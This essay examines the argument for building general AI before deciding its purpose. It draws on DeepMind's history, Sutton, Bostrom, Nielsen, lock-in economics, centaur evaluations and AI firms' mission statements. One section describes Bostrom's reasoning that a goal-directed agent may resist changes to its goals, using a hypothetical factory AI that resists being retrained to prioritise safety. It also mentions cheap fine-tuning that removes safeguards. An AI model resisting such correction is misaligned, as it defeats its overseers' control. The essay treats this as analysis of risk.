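Someone who wants to build AGI could cite the hospital's paperwork system in their favor. Its developer doesn't need to know whether the nurses will spend the hours it saves with patients or lose their jobs, because the same system works either way. Similarly, if a capable enough AI can serve almost any purpose, developers can build it now and wait to choose its purpose until people know more, perhaps with the AI's help. This defense accepts that the goal leaves its purpose open, and treats that as an advantage.

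Families do something similar when they save money before deciding what to spend it on. Saving makes sense because money can buy many things, keeps most of its value, and stays under the family's control. The build-first argument needs similar premises:

- Capability and purpose are separable, so a system that nobody built for a particular purpose can take on a good one later.
- The choice can wait, because waiting doesn't rule out the better options or make them much more expensive.
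- Someone will be able to make the choice when the time comes.

### "Solve intelligence"

DeepMind's founders based their business plan on this argument. In 2010 they told investors that step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to use it to solve everything else. McDowell (2026) presents a conversation at Stanford in which Demis Hassabis recalls that the investors were "quite confused". By solving intelligence he meant building AGI. He was fascinated by more big scientific questions than he could study in a lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help with all of them. An early report in IBTimes UK quotes him comparing DeepMind to the Apollo program, although Apollo had a more specific goal.

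DeepMind's history gives the plan some support. Its first major system learned to play Atari games using only the pixels on the screen. For months it couldn't win a point at Pong, but eventually it won whole games. DeepMind built on this approach in AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. As soon as the team got home from that match, it started the AlphaFold project, so research that began with video games ended up helping biologists.

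But DeepMind's purpose was more specific than its slogan. Hassabis had been interested in protein folding since he was an undergraduate, and he used "everything else" to mean science and medicine. AlphaFold is also a specialized system, so DeepMind carried over methods, rather than a general machine, from its work on games.

Hassabis gives the fullest recent version of the argument in the same conversation. He expects AGI in about 2030 and thinks it may be the most general-purpose technology of all. In his view, people first have to get the technology right, then design an economy for a world without scarcity, and then take up the "even harder question" of what virtue, meaning and purpose would be in such a world.

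Hassabis and Manyika (2026) discuss some limits to "everything else" in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*. Hassabis says today's methods suit problems with a vast number of possible solutions, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear objective. Protein folding meets all three conditions, but deciding how a hospital should use its nurses' spare hours doesn't meet the third, because people disagree about the objective.

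### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding good results, makes another argument for generality in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observes that AI researchers have often built human knowledge into their programs, and that this always helped at first. But computing power kept getting cheaper, and general methods that could use more of it, mainly search and learning, eventually did better. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Much the same happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes.

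If Sutton is right, a developer who designs a system around one purpose risks losing to someone who builds a general learner and waits for faster chips. General models have since caught up with specialized ones in several areas, but not all.

But the lesson is about methods. In each of these examples, researchers had already chosen a purpose, such as winning at chess or transcribing speech, and the general method served it better. So a developer could accept the bitter lesson completely and still decide today to work on care for the elderly, as long as the system learned from data instead of relying on rules written by nurses. DeLong (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a post that reprints Sutton's essay, agrees that general methods keep doing better but asks "within what problem-space" they do so.

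### Intelligence and aims

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a well-known philosophical defense of the idea that capability and purpose are separable. Its orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. For example, a strong chess player can use the same skill to beat a rival or to lose believably to a six-year-old.

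Bostrom disagrees with people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is right and want to do it. He cites David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. Bostrom borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would rather face agony next Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning around that preference.

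The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) notes that Bostrom's answers to critics also assume that final goals could be stable and strong enough to override everything else. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis and argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible, not just theoretical like AIXI.

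The thesis supports the build-first argument in one respect and weakens it in another. If it is true, a very capable system can have good aims, but somebody has to supply them, because capability doesn't bring them with it. Bostrom warns in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build. He thinks it would be easier to make an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on an island than one with human-like values. Giving a system good aims, which the argument leaves until later, may therefore be harder than making it capable.

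Postponing it could also make it harder. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it still has them later, so Bostrom argues that it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Suppose a company builds an AI agent to maximize a factory's output, and later decides that the agent should put safety first. If the agent plans well and really cares about output, it will predict that the change would reduce output, and may resist it. (Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it.)

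This problem doesn't arise for a tool with no aims of its own, and Hassabis recommends that the first AGI systems be "intelligent tools". But customers also want AI that can work on a task for days without help, and such a system is more like an agent than a tool.

### Good aims in a world of many developers

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks it wouldn't be enough for developers to solve this problem and make every AI system reliably adopt whatever purpose its owner gives it. In *ASI existential risk*, he imagines a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A system with good aims would refuse. But deep scientific knowledge has harmful uses as well as good ones (quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons), and somebody else would build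 a system that didn't refuse. Nielsen therefore thinks the power such systems confer matters more than whether people can control them.

Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's judgments of its answers, using a method that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had developed. This made the chatbot far more polite, which helped it become hugely popular, and its success helped start a race toward superintelligence. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety", which companies provide because it makes their products more attractive. The market does much less to prevent dangers that fall on everyone, such as a cheap way to start a pandemic.

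Nielsen doesn't provide enough evidence for that conclusion. It depends on how much alignment research speeds up AI, how many cheap and devastating technologies remain undiscovered, and how hard it would be to defend against them. He concedes that thinking about these risks is still at the "toy model stage". Without alignment research, companies might still have released powerful systems, which would have been harder to control.

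But Nielsen's more basic point weakens the build-first argument even if alignment research does more good than harm. A developer may be able to choose its own system's purpose later, but it can't choose the purposes of systems that other people learn to build.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares making a powerful AI system safe to making matches safe. People protect houses from fire with fire-resistant materials, building codes and alarms, not by inventing a match that can't burn houses. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. If AI needs similar protection, someone has to start work on it well before the dangerous capabilities arrive, because institutions change slowly.

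Nielsen concedes too much to the build-first side when he calls understanding reality as deeply as possible a "simple, well-defined goal", unlike alignment, which depends on disputed values. But nobody can study all of reality at once, and deciding whether to study cancer or explosives first is a choice about values. He comes close to saying this in a later essay, where he argues that people will never invent most possible technologies, so the ideas and institutions that guide the search matter.

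### What waiting costs

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, explained in 1980 why it is hard to choose the right time to control a technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Companies could have chosen a different additive fairly easily when they first put lead in gasoline, but the harm from lead was still easy to dispute. By the time the harm was hard to dispute, manufacturers all over the world had designed engines for leaded fuel.

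The dilemma partly supports building first, because it explains why early decisions about purpose are often badly informed. Collingridge didn't consider it hopeless, and he favored rules that adapt to new evidence. Hassabis wants much the same for AI. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes another response, predicting as early as possible the different futures a technology might bring. This is difficult even for experts. As Nielsen recounts, the designers of a hydrogen bomb tested by the United States in 1954 expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would do nothing. Adaptable rules help only if acting late still works. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that it may not if a technology spreads quickly and one failure sets off others.

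*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) explains why researchers may neglect a technology even when they know that people will want it one day. When nearly everyone drove gasoline cars, improving gasoline engines could earn money immediately. Improving electric cars would earn money only once tastes changed, and by then a rival would probably have invented something better and taken the profits. In Acemoglu's economic model, as it becomes certain that rivals will improve on every invention, profit-seeking scientists spend all their time on the current technology, although a planner who cared about everyone's gains would still reserve some time for the future one.

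Early investment in one technology can make it harder to switch to another later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that technologies A and B start out equal, and each unit of B is worth 1.3 times as much to society as a unit of A. Investors back A because they can sell it sooner, so A improves by 20% a year and B by only 10%. If they switch to B, B will improve by 20% a year and A by 10%.

| Years of backing A | Level of A | Level of B | Value of B (level × 1.3) | Years B would then need to catch up |
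|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 | None |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.33 | 1.73 | None |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.61 | 2.09 | About 2 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 2.59 | 3.37 | About 7 |

After five years A stands at 2.49 and B at 1.61. Even if buyers now start paying B's full value, B will reach only 2.09, so an investor who considers only this year will keep choosing A. If investors had backed B from the start, it would now be worth 3.23. A patient investor would still switch, since B would overtake A in about two years. But after the third year, every further year of backing A adds a year to the time B needs to catch up, so eventually hardly any investors are patient enough to switch. This is lock-in, a state in which an early choice has become too costly to reverse.

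The example leaves out that as A improves, its products become plentiful and cheap, which makes further work on A less profitable. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) works out when this effect is strong enough to prevent lock-in. The answer depends on two numbers: path dependence, which is how much past progress in a field makes further progress there easier, and how easily one technology can substitute for the other. If the two multiply to more than 1, research almost always ends up entirely in one technology. If they multiply to less than 1, the neglected technology becomes profitable enough to attract researchers again.

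Acemoglu's main estimates give a product of about 0.4 for industrial automation, less than 0.1 for medical research and about 0.5 for clean and dirty car technologies. None of these fields seems permanently stuck, but the market can still push technology too far in one direction. Acemoglu estimates that automation imposes a hidden cost of about 7% on workers. Path dependence helps amplify the effect, so the best ratio of automation technology to technology that makes workers more productive would be 18% lower than the market's. The resulting loss is only about 1% of consumption, although some versions of the estimate are higher, and he urges caution about all of them.

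These results are fairly encouraging for people who want to decide later, but they come from patents and medical articles rather than AI. Path dependence could be stronger in AI, because a frontier developer that does well in one direction gains customers, data and money to continue in it.

### Who would choose?

Even if the choice can wait, somebody has to be able to make it later. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, would work out what future it wants before doing anything irreversible. Hassabis suggests something similar on a smaller scale in McDowell's transcript. He proposes building AGI as a tool, using it to study consciousness, and only then deciding whether to make machines that at least seem conscious. He calls that decision a "second Rubicon" and says society may not want to cross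 it.

Choosing AGI's purpose after building it would have advantages. People would know what AGI could do. If it had also made them much richer, they could spend years arguing about what to do next.

But developers might not give them those years. Hassabis says developers are in a prisoners' dilemma, where anyone who takes longer to make a system safe loses ground to someone who doesn't. If competition stops companies from pausing before AGI, it isn't obvious why they would be able to pause afterward.

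A single dominant developer wouldn't have this problem, but it wouldn't need to consult anyone either. Nielsen doubts that the companies racing to build superintelligence can also lead the reform of government while "remaining uncorrupted by the enormous power they'll wield". A long reflection therefore seems to need either an agreement among rivals or a leader willing to share power, and AGI wouldn't automatically produce either.

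The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Many of its physicists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When it became clear that Germany was no longer trying, they had a natural opportunity to reconsider what the bomb was for. According to Nielsen, Joseph Rotblat was the only physicist who left. The others weren't necessarily wrong to stay, but work on a capability can easily continue after its original purpose has gone, and its builders may have little say in the next one.

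### What defenders can say in reply

Defenders of building first can point out that a short round of further training, called fine-tuning, can change a model's behavior for a small fraction of the cost of the original training. If changing direction is that easy, the example of A and B exaggerates how much is lost by waiting.

However, Nielsen cites alarming evidence on this point. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to fine-tune an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus. If changing a model's purpose costs so little, developers can improve it later, but other people can also make it worse.

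Changing the purpose later would also require changing more than the model. Nielsen argues that no one could simply turn off Facebook or X if they proved bad for society, because too many people and powerful interests now depend on them. Similarly, a hospital that had replaced half its nurses with AI could change the AI's instructions in an afternoon, but it would need years to train new nurses.

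Another argument for waiting is that people who choose a direction early have often chosen badly. Acemoglu acknowledges "myriad examples" of governments that tried to pick winning technologies and failed, and the chess and speech researchers Sutton describes bet on the wrong methods. But backing general capability is also a bet that could fail. These failures are a better argument for pursuing a variety of directions than for putting off every choice. Acemoglu (2011) thinks it helps to have some researchers who work on neglected technologies because they enjoy them or disagree about the future. His later paper adds that governments can correct for measurable harms, such as pollution, without guessing which technology will win.

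The hardest reply to answer is that people will die because of the delay. The physicist John Wheeler, who worked on the atomic bomb, lost his brother Joe in the fighting near Florence in 1944. According to Nielsen, Wheeler regretted that the bomb hadn't come sooner, since it would have saved Joe. Parents whose child has an untreatable disease could feel the same way about AGI. If AGI would find a treatment that saves 200,000 people a year, delaying it by ten years would mean two million more deaths.

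That calculation assumes that nothing else could find the treatment. Even Hassabis, the man behind the slogan, says in McDowell's transcript that if he could have waved a magic wand, researchers would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. It might have taken ten years longer, but in the meantime they would have used parts of the work to make more specialized systems for particular purposes, like AlphaFold. If one of those systems found the treatment after three years, 600,000 people would die waiting for it instead of two million. That would still be a terrible loss, and whether the delay would be justified depends on how likely the extra years are to prevent something worse.

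### When building first makes sense

The build-first argument is strongest when mistakes are small and reversible. DeepMind met these conditions fairly well in its early years. A program that lost at Pong harmed nobody, and no industry depended on it. The founders also faced little competition, so they had time to decide what to do with their methods.

A developer of highly capable general AI must also be able to change the system's aims after training. Other people must be unable to remove its safeguards, or unable to do much damage if they do. Alternative technologies must keep enough researchers and money to catch up. The people who will live with the results, including nurses and carers, need the time and authority to make the choice.

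Deciding the purpose later is easier for some general systems than for others. A model that only proves theorems for mathematicians is fairly easy to put to a new use, but an autonomous agent that runs much of a country's office work is harder to repurpose because thousands of employers will have reorganized their businesses around it. A developer who wants to leave such an agent's purpose open still has to decide some things before building it, such as which alternatives to preserve, what defenses to fund, and who will have a say later.

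## Does the stated goal change what developers build?

Developers might build the same systems whatever they called their goal. If so, the complaints about what the term "AGI" leaves unstated matter much less.

Critics usually think a stated goal shapes products through a series of steps. A company announces a goal and picks a measure of progress that fits it. Its researchers then train systems to score well on that measure, its managers fund and hire for that work, and customers end up with a product that scores well. Each step is plausible, but there is much more research on some than on others. The critics' main worry is that the goal of AGI favors automation (using AI to do a task in place of a person) over augmentation (using AI to help a person do it).

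### Two ways to build a customer-service system

A telephone company might ask two developers for AI to handle billing complaints. The first developer wants to build machines that outperform humans, so it measures how many complaints its system settles alone. The second wants to make clerks better at their jobs, so it measures how many complaints a clerk settles with its system's help.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call the second kind of test a "centaur evaluation" and think machine learning researchers should use such tests much more often. Their project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, summarizes a system's results as Y = f(K, L), where Y is how well the task goes, K is the computing budget, and L is the number of minutes a person spends. The AI alone scores f(K, 0), the person alone f(0, L), and the pair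 f(K, L).

With invented numbers, the results for 100 complaints might look like this:

| | No AI | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clerk | 0 | 70 | 55 |
| A clerk with 400 minutes | 60 | 74 | 88 |

The first developer would choose A and the second would choose B. System A answers every complaint with equal confidence, so the clerk has to check all 100 answers at four minutes each and catches only a few of the 30 mistakes. System B settles 55 complaints and passes the other 45 to the clerk, along with the relevant entries from each customer's account. The clerk can spend almost nine minutes on each of these and settles 33 of them.

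The measure then affects later decisions. To improve A, the first developer buys transcripts of old complaints and rewards the system for closing cases. Passing a case to a clerk counts as a failure, so training discourages it. The developer hires engineers who can connect the system directly to customers' accounts, and tells investors what share of complaints needs no clerk. The second developer records which of the system's suggestions clerks use, correct or ignore. It hires people who can design screens and run experiments, and tells investors how many more complaints each clerk settles.

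The telephone company also has more reason to keep its clerks if it buys B than if it buys A. With A, 400 minutes of a clerk's time settles only four more complaints, which at $18 an hour costs $30 per complaint. With B, the same time settles 33 more, at about $3.60 each. A manager who bought A might conclude that clerks weren't worth their wages, even though they would have been well worth them with B.

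B isn't the better product for everyone. A customer with a simple problem at three in the morning might prefer A, and if A improved until it settled 95 complaints alone, a clerk would have little to add. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) also argues for more tests of people working with AI. It still recommends cheap tests of AI alone for screening, along with simulated users for quick experiments and real people for systems close to release.

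### Where the measures come from

OpenAI's history only partly fits the first step of the chain. Its charter, published in April 2018, defined AGI by economically valuable work. That same month Clark (2018), OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a US House subcommittee that much of its research was about advancing AI "in specific areas". One of his examples was a project to build systems that could beat human champions at the video game Dota 2. Hardly anyone plays Dota 2 for a living, so the project was a poor match for the economic part of the charter's definition. It did match the rest, because the system played on its own and OpenAI could see whether it beat people.

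Developers also have reasons unrelated to AGI to test AI on its own. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, studies with human participants take time and money, their results are harder to reproduce, and many machine learning teams have little experience designing experiments. The lab also blames a tradition dating back to the Turing test, in which a machine shows intelligence by passing for a human. That tradition is closer to the goal of AGI but decades older than the term "AGI".

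A well-known study, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, examined what researchers claim to value. According to Abeba Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the team labeled the values expressed in more than 3,500 sentences from 100 of the most highly cited papers at two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Agreement between the labelers was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that in a 2021 version of the study, the most common value was performance, which appeared in 87% of the papers.

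This shows that influential researchers highly valued performance, but not that AGI was the reason. The sample goes back to 2008, when most of the field was working on narrow systems. Valuing performance also doesn't commit anyone to automation, since a researcher could try to maximize the performance of a clerk working with a machine.

*Metaethical Perspectives* argues that the emphasis on performance reinforces itself, because researchers follow the direction that was rewarded in earlier papers. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, by Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, makes a similar argument with an analogy from biology. Traits that evolved for one purpose sometimes become vital for another. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly. An idea in AI might likewise become useful later, but if benchmarks are the only route to recognition,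 researchers may drop it before anyone finds out.

There is surprisingly little measurement behind these arguments about how benchmarks affect research. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that economists usually treat the direction of technology as a result of prices or policy, and seldom study the effects of leaderboards, publication norms and benchmark design.

### Would a different measure favor different systems?

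Developers' choice of test would matter little if the system that works best alone were also the best at helping people. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this is so on seven realistic work tasks. Each model first did the task itself, then wrote advice for a weaker "worker" model, which did the task with that advice. A panel of language models compared the results without knowing which model had produced them, and the researchers repeated everything ten times.

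The two rankings were only modestly correlated. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the task best did not give the best help. So the choice of measure can change which model ranks higher, as it did for systems A and B.

Only one model's advice improved the worker's results on average, and on three tasks the worker did better with no advice than with advice from any model. Critics of solo testing could say that developers have neglected the skill of helping because nobody tests it. But giving good advice may also be harder than doing the job, as many experts find when they try to teach. The worker was a model, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have used the advice, and an experienced clerk might have ignored the bad parts.

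Experiments with people also suggest that the measure matters. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which a more accurate AI could make a team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. In a study of creative work by Chen and Chan, which they also describe, non-experts who wrote something themselves and asked a language model for feedback came closer to expert quality. Experts who let the model write the main content produced worse work because they stayed too close to its draft. The same model can therefore help or harm depending on how a product presents it.

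*CentaurEval* (2025), a programming benchmark, goes further by using tasks that are meant to need both a person and an AI. The tasks involve messy real-world context that models struggle with, and too much work for people to do efficiently by hand. This is a good way to compare systems as partners, but it can't show how often real programming needs a partnership, because the designers selected tasks that do. Some of these tasks may also stop needing a person once the next model comes out.

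Centaur evaluations are still rare, and Haupt and Brynjolfsson describe their own as in preparation on their project page. So there is decent evidence that a different measure would favor different systems, but little about whether developers who adopted it would build different products.

### Where the money goes

If investors cared only about replacing people, they might put most of their money into tasks that workers would rather keep. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers between January and May 2025, covering 104 occupations and 844 computer-based tasks. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do each task for them completely, and 52 AI experts rated how well current systems could do it.

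Workers' average rating of their desire for automation was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks, even though the survey had asked them to think about losing their jobs and about whether they enjoyed the work. Their most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. But in arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had an average above 3. Workers also tended to want more human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and in 47 of the 104 occupations the most common preference was an equal partnership with AI.

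Shao and colleagues then used a language model to match the tasks with companies backed by Y Combinator, a well-known investor in start-ups. They report that 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers had relatively little desire to automate, but the average number of companies per task didn't differ significantly between the tasks workers wanted to automate and the ones they didn't. Investors seem to have been indifferent to workers' wishes rather than opposed to them.

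The investment was also uneven across occupations. The five with the most matches were all in computing or business analysis. Research papers on AI agents focused somewhat more on tasks that workers wanted to automate and that AI couldn't yet do well, but they also clustered around computer science. Perhaps software developers notice other developers' problems and know that employers will pay to solve them.

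Most start-ups don't claim to be building AGI, so the study provides little evidence about how that goal affects frontier developers. If anything, it suggests that companies can neglect what workers want without having AGI as a goal. Other people's wishes also count. For example, a customer who has spent a long time on hold may want complaint handling automated even if the clerk who does it doesn't.

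### How people use the products

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude, has some of the best data on how people use what developers build. It classifies a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user develops the work with Claude, checks work with it or learns from it.

On Claude.ai, the consumer version, automation slightly overtook augmentation in 2025, but this soon reversed. Anthropic's *Economic Research* gives 52% augmentation and 45% automation for November 2025, and PPC Land gives 53% augmentation for February 2026. Automation was much more common among businesses that build Claude into their own software, at 77% of uses in a September 2025 Anthropic report. Anthropic (2026) found that this share had fallen sharply by February, but the fall may not mean much. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding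 agent, splits work into small requests that count as separate tasks, and PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Automated help with payments and billing was common among the business uses, so the first developer's system has real counterparts.

The June 2026 report rates how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than giving an overall split (Anthropic, 2026). Sessions in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than those in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two thirds of the gap came from Claude Code users delegating more when they asked for the same kinds of output. To produce a blog post, for example, people typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in the chat and office products but wrote a single prompt in Claude Code.

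More capable models explain only part of this gap. When Anthropic compared only sessions that used its mid-range model, Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points, and it concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. Some of the gap may be due to people who want to delegate choosing Claude Code in the first place. Even so, Anthropic sells the same model in one product that people mostly work with and another that they mostly delegate to. Its mission is the same for both, so the mission can't explain the difference, although differences between their customers can.

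Customers want AI both to help them work and to do some of their work for them. Anthropic asked about 9,700 regular Claude users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped for meaningful work in collaboration with AI, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. (Respondents weren't typical workers, since roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.) Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles around AI. So buyers still influence whether a finished product replaces people or helps them.

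### OpenAI's changes of wording

OpenAI has changed how it describes its goal several times, which allows a rough test of whether the words matter. According to index.vn, the 2018 charter mentioned AGI 12 times. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, mentions it twice. The new principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They omit the charter's promise to assist a rival that comes close to AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) concludes that OpenAI has toned down its talk of AGI as a holy grail and now presents AI more as a tool that is already changing society.

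Six weeks later AGI was back. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, use the word six times in a document of about the same length, and list three main goals:

- Build an automated AI researcher, which would speed up and increasingly automate research.
- Accelerate the economy, while working to share the gains widely.
- Give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" to use however they choose.

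Counting mentions of AGI is therefore a poor way to tell what a company is aiming for. The June list is more informative because each goal can be measured differently. OpenAI could judge the automated researcher by the share of its research that AI does, the economic goal by productivity, and the personal AGI by its price and number of users.

The measures could also conflict. OpenAI can't use the same chip to run experiments for the automated researcher and answer a customer's question at the same time, and Altman and Pachocki don't say which goal comes first. But they give a date only for the automated researcher, expecting that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its human researchers. If stated goals affect budgets, managers will probably find it easier to demand chips for a goal with a deadline than for one without.

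Altman and Pachocki also write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and that people should go on deciding what is worth doing. This is compatible with automating research, since they want the system to remain steerable and accountable to people. But it is hard to see what that statement would require OpenAI to stop building, because a company could automate a great many jobs without automating everything.

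OpenAI's stated reason for needing enormous sums has changed more than the need itself. In 2019, when OpenAI created a new legal structure to raise more capital, Brockman and Sutskever's *The OpenAI Mission* justified it by the need to build safe AGI and distribute its benefits. Altman now defends "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" as the result of a belief in universal prosperity. There is no obvious break in OpenAI's products either. Around the time of the April principles, heise online noted, OpenAI was promoting GPT-5.5 as an agent-like model for software development, research and data analysis. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, was a more capable general model.

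But this is weak evidence that the new wording had no effect. Neither document breaks down OpenAI's spending by goal, so outsiders can't see whether money moved from one goal to another. Companies also plan data centers and training runs long in advance, so products released in September probably reflect decisions made before April. An effect of the new wording might not show up until 2027 or later.

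### Meta's personal superintelligence

In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he promised everyone an AI that would help them achieve their own goals. He contrasted this with the aim of others in the industry, who he said wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards "automating all valuable work" and leave humanity to live on a "dole", a description close to a hostile paraphrase of OpenAI's charter.

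Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and offered some new hires more than $200 million, according to Entrepreneur. Those researchers presumably brought their methods and ideas about progress with them. This suggests the wording of Meta's goal made little difference, since otherwise it should have hired different people and made different products.

The clearest difference in products was that Meta had released many of its models openly, so anyone could run and modify them. This suits a promise to put power in people's hands. But Meta was already doing this before the letter, in which Zuckerberg warned that the company would have to be careful about what it released. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open approach. There may be good safety reasons for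 doing so, but one would expect the opposite from the slogan. Smart glasses also suit a personal assistant, but Meta had been selling them since 2021.

Other companies have moved towards Meta's wording. OpenAI now promises a personal AGI, and Microsoft talks of "humanist superintelligence". But people use AI for personal purposes however its developer describes the goal. Anthropic's mission refers to "advanced AI" and doesn't mention AGI or personal use, yet 42% of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026 were personal.

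Zuckerberg later published a much longer letter, which proposed "individual empowerment as the source of prosperity". PPC Land, which covers the advertising business, points out that the 6,500-word letter never mentions advertising, which pays for Meta's AI. An assistant that knows what someone wants from life could be very good both at helping them get it and at choosing which advertisements to show them, and the phrase "personal superintelligence" fits either product.

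### What people in the labs think about

A stated goal could also affect products without any formal measure, by influencing what people think about at work. In June 2026 Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the AI safety community's focus on AGI narrows thinking in the labs. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, defended the focus.

Such a focus could easily narrow people's thinking. If everyone at a meeting is discussing a future system that can do anything alone, nobody may ask how a clerk is supposed to notice when today's system refunds the wrong customer. But dam engineers plan for the worst flood a dam is likely to face, even though most days are dry. Safety researchers can likewise reasonably spend much of their time on the most dangerous systems anyone is likely to build, especially if few other people are doing so.

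Both effects could be real, and it is hard to tell from outside which is larger, because there is no record of the ideas that nobody had. It would be useful to compare safety teams with similar budgets at companies that talk constantly about AGI and companies that rarely do. If both groups worked on much the same problems, Ngo's worry would look exaggerated.

### Customers, investors and rivals

The rival explanation is that companies decide what to build based on what customers will buy, what investors will fund and what competitors release, and then choose AGI as a slogan to suit the plan.

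An employer that pays 200 clerks will pay a lot for a system that can do the work of 100, so it isn't surprising that business uses of Claude leaned towards automation. Customer demand also explains why companies with differently worded goals hire the same people and sell similar products. Altman and Pachocki nearly admit this when they write that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape".

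OpenAI's early statements fit the rival explanation too. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprints the launch announcement, in which OpenAI wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", close to Meta's wording ten years later, and described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Willison found the phrase about financial return again in the mission statement from OpenAI's 2016 tax filing, along with a wish to share its plans openly. OpenAI later came to need a great deal of money, which made such wording awkward, and neither the phrase nor the wish is in the one-sentence mission that Altman repeats today.

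Commercial interests may also influence academic research. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that papers from industry received significantly more citations than papers from universities. It suggests that scientists with corporate ties may steer their research, consciously or not, towards what is valuable to companies. That is a reasonable guess, but the citation figures don't establish it, because industry papers may have been cited more often if companies had better computers or hired better researchers.

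The rival explanation is much worse at explaining how these companies began. In 2010 nobody was paying DeepMind to play Atari games, and its plan to solve intelligence confused the investors who heard it. OpenAI's Dota 2 project wasn't an obvious way to make money either. A company that only followed demand would probably have built something like a better spam filter. The OpenAI founders' belief in general intelligence seems to be a large part of why the company existed and why it later wanted so much capital. To that extent the goal created the need for revenue, which then influenced the products.

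A stated goal's influence may depend on the company's age. Founders with patient investors and no customers can build almost whatever their goal calls for. Once a company has a billion users and enormous computing bills, its managers have to weigh the goal against everything else they worry about. They may still use it to decide close cases, such as which of two equally profitable products to build first, but rewording it at that stage probably changes less than the critics hope.

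### How to tell the explanations apart

If OpenAI moved computing power to the automated researcher only after naming it as a goal, that would suggest the goal had some effect. If OpenAI moved it a year earlier, the June plan merely described a decision the company had already made. Job advertisements could provide similar evidence, and outsiders can read them.

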